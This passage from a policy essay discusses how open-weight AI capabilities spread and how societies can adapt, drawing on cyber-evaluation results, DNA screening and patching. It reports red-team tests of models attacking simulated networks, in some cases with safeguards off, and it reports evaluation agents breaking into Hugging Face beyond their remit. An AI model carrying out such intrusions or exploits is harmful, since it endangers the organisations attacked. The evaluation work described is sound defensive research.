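The concentration of chips keeps any particular ability restricted for only a limited time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls as chips become cheaper and training methods improve. The paper distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more people afford to reach that level. The performance effect lets everyone, including the richest developers, reach a higher level for the same money.

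Suppose that an ability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls threefold each year. After t years, it costs:

$1 billion ÷ 3ᵗ

A university with $10 million could afford to train the $1 billion model after about 4.2 years. By then, a company still spending $1 billion would get what $100 billion buys at today's efficiency, so the university would match the old model but remain behind the company. The largest developers are also spending more each year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 annually.

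Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Publication can shorten that time greatly, because people who use published weights don't have to repeat the training. For them, the access effect depends on the cost of running the model, which has fallen much faster than the threefold rate in the example. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

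*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU, costing less than $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. Small models seem to have kept improving quickly in 2026, judging by Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on a well-equipped laptop. But benchmarks can overstate what small models can do, because developers may train them for those tests, so the real lag is probably longer for difficult or unfamiliar work.

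Tests of Kimi K3's ability to carry out computer attacks show both effects. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran these tests in July 2026. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting 41 recent flaws in browser software, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the best hosted models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models completed it six or seven times.

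An attack that only a few hosted models could complete had therefore become possible, although much less reliably, with weights anyone could download. The institutes had switched off the hosted models' outer safeguards for the comparison, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

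Even a body that controls a scarce input may have little influence on the final result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Most theory about public goods assumed that everyone's contributions add up, but he pointed out two other cases. On a low island where each resident maintains a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected. When several batteries defend a city against a single missile, the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

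If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, the amount X that everyone receives in each case is:

Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The table shows who has leverage when three bodies contribute 9, 5 and 2.

| | Result now | If the first adds 1 | If the second adds 1 | If the third adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
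| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Preventing the release of a dangerous ability is close to a weakest-link problem. If several developers hold equally dangerous models, the least careful one determines whether the public gets one of them. A developer that is already careful achieves nothing by testing its own model for another month, but it might achieve a lot by giving the least careful developer its tests and the staff to run them. Likewise, a government can achieve more by persuading one reluctant country than by tightening its own law again.

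Hirshleifer found that people neglect a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, because anyone who falls short lowers everyone's protection, including their own. That reasoning assumes that everyone fears the harm. A developer may expect to profit from a release while others bear the harm, and then it has no reason to be as careful as they are. In that case, appealing to a shared interest is not enough, and the others need to control something the developer wants, such as chips or access to a market.

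Inventing a safeguard is a best-shot problem because if one laboratory found a way to keep a model refusing after hostile training, everyone else could copy the method. The organisations with the most money, chips and skilled people are best placed to find one, but each may wait for another to pay. Hirshleifer expected such problems to be neglected more than ordinary public goods. A government or a group of developers could solve this by paying one capable team.

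Research is also uncertain, so the pure best-shot formula is misleading. If three teams try different ideas and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, so the two extra teams help. Smaller laboratories and universities can therefore matter, especially if they can experiment on a published model that is close to the best.

The benefits of spreading a defence mostly add up, because each hospital that repairs its software removes one target, whatever the others do. No single hospital has much leverage, but a software supplier that automatically updates ten thousand hospitals has a great deal. Some defences depend more on their weakest point, as when an attacker can enter a whole network through its least protected computer. An official has to know how contributions combine before deciding whom to approach. The United States may be the best-placed country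 to invent a safeguard, but its influence over a release depends on whether it can reach the least careful developer.

### The argument from dependence

Restrictions on open weights can also increase the leverage of those who already have the most. Gomes starts from the fact that most countries cannot train a leading model. He cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and that 30 of those countries offered the processors AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. A public body elsewhere often has to choose between running a downloaded model on modest machines and sending its data to a foreign provider. If a government restricts open-weight models without offering another option, only the foreign provider is left.

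Gomes also expects some users to disobey. They may run models in secret, or turn to providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators would know less about what they were doing. He cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

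Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what would happen if a government restricted open-weight models. The employees in the survey were evading their employers' bans on public AI tools, often by using a hosted service. The smuggling was small compared with the legal supply. At about $25,000 a chip, $160 million buys 6,400 chips, which is about 8% of Horinger's capacity. Other smuggling networks surely exist, but this evidence is consistent with a control that some people evade and that still works fairly well. Gomes's argument is more convincing for small models, which users can run in private without smuggling anything.

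In June 2026, the American order against Anthropic cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, which made the danger of depending on a foreign provider much less hypothetical. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best hosted models is a privilege that another state can withdraw within days. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need models that no supplier can withdraw and that can be adapted to secret data on machines with no outside connection. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found that these users similarly valued working offline, keeping their data private and avoiding silent updates.

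Tan and colleagues reply that open weights do not spread the power to train models. When they wrote, rich private companies had trained all of the strongest and most widely used open models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) adds that an organisation that builds on someone else's weights inherits whatever went into them. The organisation can train the model to behave differently, but good test results do not prove that it has removed every hidden fault.

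The two arguments are about different activities, and both are largely right. Woodward and Rogoyski explicitly separate these activities. They think most states can control how they run models, what data they use and what rules apply, but hardly any can train leading models at the pace of the United States and China. Published weights help greatly with running a model but very little with training the next one.

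Published weights also improve a country's bargaining position. Suppose the best hosted model is worth 100 a year to a country and the best model on its own machines is worth 70. If the provider cuts it off, the country loses 30 instead of 100, so the threat of a cutoff is much less effective. But if the hosted model's worth doubles and nobody publishes a better open one, the loss rises to 130. A downloaded model protects a country against a sudden loss of service, but that protection weakens unless new releases continue. Many of those releases now come from China, so a country that relies on them has exchanged some dependence on American providers for dependence on Chinese ones.

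Gomes would keep models open and place controls in the chips instead. He discusses FlexHEG, a proposal to add a secure processor to each AI chip to check compliance with agreed rules. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only on approved machines, and chips that failed to report regularly would lose some performance. Older chips would keep working for years without these controls, so the controls would take effect gradually. Existing methods for protecting a calculation from interference also work mainly on ordinary processors, which on average run these models about 12 times slower than AI chips do.

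No licence or takedown can provide the leverage this plan would give over published models, at least those that need a data centre. However, the plan relies on Nvidia, TSMC and the governments that can direct them, which are among the bodies whose power worries Gomes. He therefore wants several states to set the rules together and regional authorities to check compliance. A country that distrusted the arrangement could buy Huawei's chips instead if enough were available, and a person with a small model could keep running it on a laptop they already own.

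## Preparing for copies that stay in circulation

Even when nobody can control the copies of a published model, governments and organisations can make its abilities less harmful, for example by fixing software it could help someone break into. They usually get some warning, because hosted models tend to reach a new ability before open-weight models match it. This delay is called the capability lag.

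### How long the warning lasts

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at computer attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AISI paper that gives both estimates.

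AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier hosted model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technically minded novice could usually solve 18 of them, while the eight hardest normally take ten years' experience. On the full set, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated company network. One such network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the attack requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

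AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The networks had no defenders or alarms, and the results don't cover other skills, such as biology. AISI also could not tell from the results how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that had made unusually large advances in April.

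Later measurements gave similar figures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well on three new, better-defended networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the level of skill available to everyone had risen. Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

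The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts came in July, only three months later. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best hosted models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American counterpart. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

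1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

On a real network, the failed attempts might alert somebody, which could not happen in the simulation.

Hosted models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind hosted ones, one could do the same in the first half of 2027.

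### Using the time

Suppose that open-weight models match a hosted model's skill after five months, and that an organisation needs seven months to fix the weakness this skill exposes. Even if it starts on the first day, it is exposed for two months. If L is the lag, r is the time the repair takes and s is the delay before it starts, then the period of exposure is:

E = s + r − L, or zero if the result is negative

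If the organisation in the example waits three months before it starts, it is exposed for five months instead of two.

An organisation may be at risk even before the lag ends, because people misuse hosted models too. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner argues against trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading indefinitely. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land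 comes under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new ability, which increases L. Researchers can also forecast the ability before any model has it, which lets organisations start early and makes s negative. In the example, a forecast two months ahead would be enough to remove the exposure.

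Anthropic used such a buffer when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after the announcement, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was useful. The number of flaws found doesn't show how many organisations had installed a fix by September.

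Searching for flaws can be cheap. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month in which staff used AI models to look for weaknesses in nine government organisations. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £1,400 per organisation, excluding the time staff spent checking the findings and making repairs. They could trace a weakness from one service into another, which ordinary scanning tools cannot do. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

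### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to do with the time. It distinguishes measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from an AI capability that people already have. Climate policy similarly separates cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer climate.

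Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by when it interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which is avoidance, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, which is defence. The table applies the same division to software flaws and dangerous biology.

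| | Attack through a software flaw | Attack with a pathogen made from ordered DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecute attackers across borders | Screen DNA orders and refuse suspicious ones |
| Defence | Find and fix flaws, and share warnings of attacks | Detect outbreaks early and hand out stored protective equipment |
| Remedy | Switch to backup systems and restore services from a practised plan | Treat the sick and produce vaccines quickly |

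Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. A company can screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. Screening can work even when nobody can control the model, because someone who learned from it which sequence to order would still need a company to ship the DNA, and the company can refuse.

Screening has gaps, though. A customer could split an order among several companies, or request a sequence unlike anything on the list. A buyer refused by nine companies can also try a tenth, which makes screening close to a weakest-link problem. Toner suggests expanding screening during the buffer, similar to the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, but describes this and other proposals as a sketch by a non-expert in biosecurity.

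A measure that seems sound may not work in practice, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. Society identifies a risk, assesses possible responses, carries out the best ones, and measures the results before starting again. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. For example, a government could have inspectors place disguised test orders with companies that sell synthetic DNA. If 30 out of 100 companies shipped the orders, the government would know which ones to help or fine, and could repeat the test a year later.

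### What attackers and defenders did in 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that companies were finding.

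On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers were pairing automated hacking tools, built by security testers to check defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than a person, and cost little to run. In AISI's July comparison, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

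The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools also made so much noise on a network that defenders could easily detect them, although later tools may be quieter. These findings are reassuring, but the victims evidently did not have such defences in place in time.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from published weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 4 September, which fits the timing, but the NCSC did not blame any particular model or say how many attackers used open models instead of resold access. Some of the attackers who used open models would presumably have used a hosted one if no open model were available, so the marginal risk from open models is smaller than the whole rise. Nobody has published a figure for it.

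Open-weight models also helped defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Because they ran the model on their own machines, they did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the records to anyone outside the company. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had powered the attack. The intruders turned out to be agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and came from OpenAI, a developer that hosts its models. METR found in August that about 700 of the agents had joined in.

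Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities attackers already have (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the case to argue against limits on American models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

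That advice is sensible but will be hard for a small organisation to follow. GLM-5.2 is so large that a local clinic is unlikely to own machines that can run it. The clinic could rent them, but it would then have to send the attacker's data and its own passwords off-site. The provider of a hosted model could solve part of the problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them a version that refuses less.

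### Why fixes take longer than attacks

One person's use of a patch that repairs a software flaw leaves no less of it for others, as with a weight file, but installing it can take skilled workers, whose time is limited. They may have to find the affected machines, test the patch and restart a service that people are using. Publishing a patch therefore does not ensure that it gets installed, and the same is true of a corrected version of a model.

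Suppose 10,000 hospitals each need two hours of staff time to test and install one patch, or 20,000 hours in total. An attacker who spends $1,000 developing a working attack can use it on every hospital that has not installed the patch, so the development cost could be as little as ten cents per hospital.

A patch can even help the attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Firefox's developers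 could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

AI is also increasing the number of patches. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, noted in November that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also quotes Horne as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The labour does not grow in proportion to the number of patches, because a hospital can install hundreds of fixes together and many programs update themselves. The burden is greatest for old or specialised systems that staff must test with each update.

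Defenders might also use AI to install and check patches, but Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that they could not yet use it as freely as attackers. An attacker can usually try again after an AI tool makes a mistake, but a hospital may lose its patient records for the day, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge even though that takes more time. Spending money on installing patches may therefore protect more people than spending the same amount on finding more flaws.

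### Harms that take years to prepare for

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that some harms, especially biological ones, may arrive before a defence is ready. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models generally lag by four to eight months. It also found that AI models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that once such models run on local machines, nobody can detect their misuse for weapons.

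Vaccinating a million people takes much longer than updating a million computers, which a software company can do overnight. If a country needed two years to develop and distribute a vaccine and the lag was six months, its people would be exposed for 18 months. Defence against disease has no close equivalent to good patching habits, which would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC saw.

A country can prepare before it knows which pathogen an attacker will choose. It can store protective equipment, watch for unusual outbreaks and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Toner also recommends work on drugs that act against many viruses. An attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out laboratory work that a model can explain but not do. DNA screening could therefore stop some attempts before any medicine is ready.

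These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, and Toner does not claim that they will always work. A buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive at once, or a new technique may suddenly add much more capability to models that people already hold. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, so some of that time has gone. The argument concerns misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

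For harms of this kind, delay and preparation work best together. If developers held back the dangerous ability for another six months and no rival published it, exposure would fall from 18 months to 12. If the country had also begun its vaccine work a year before the hosted model appeared, it would fall to zero.
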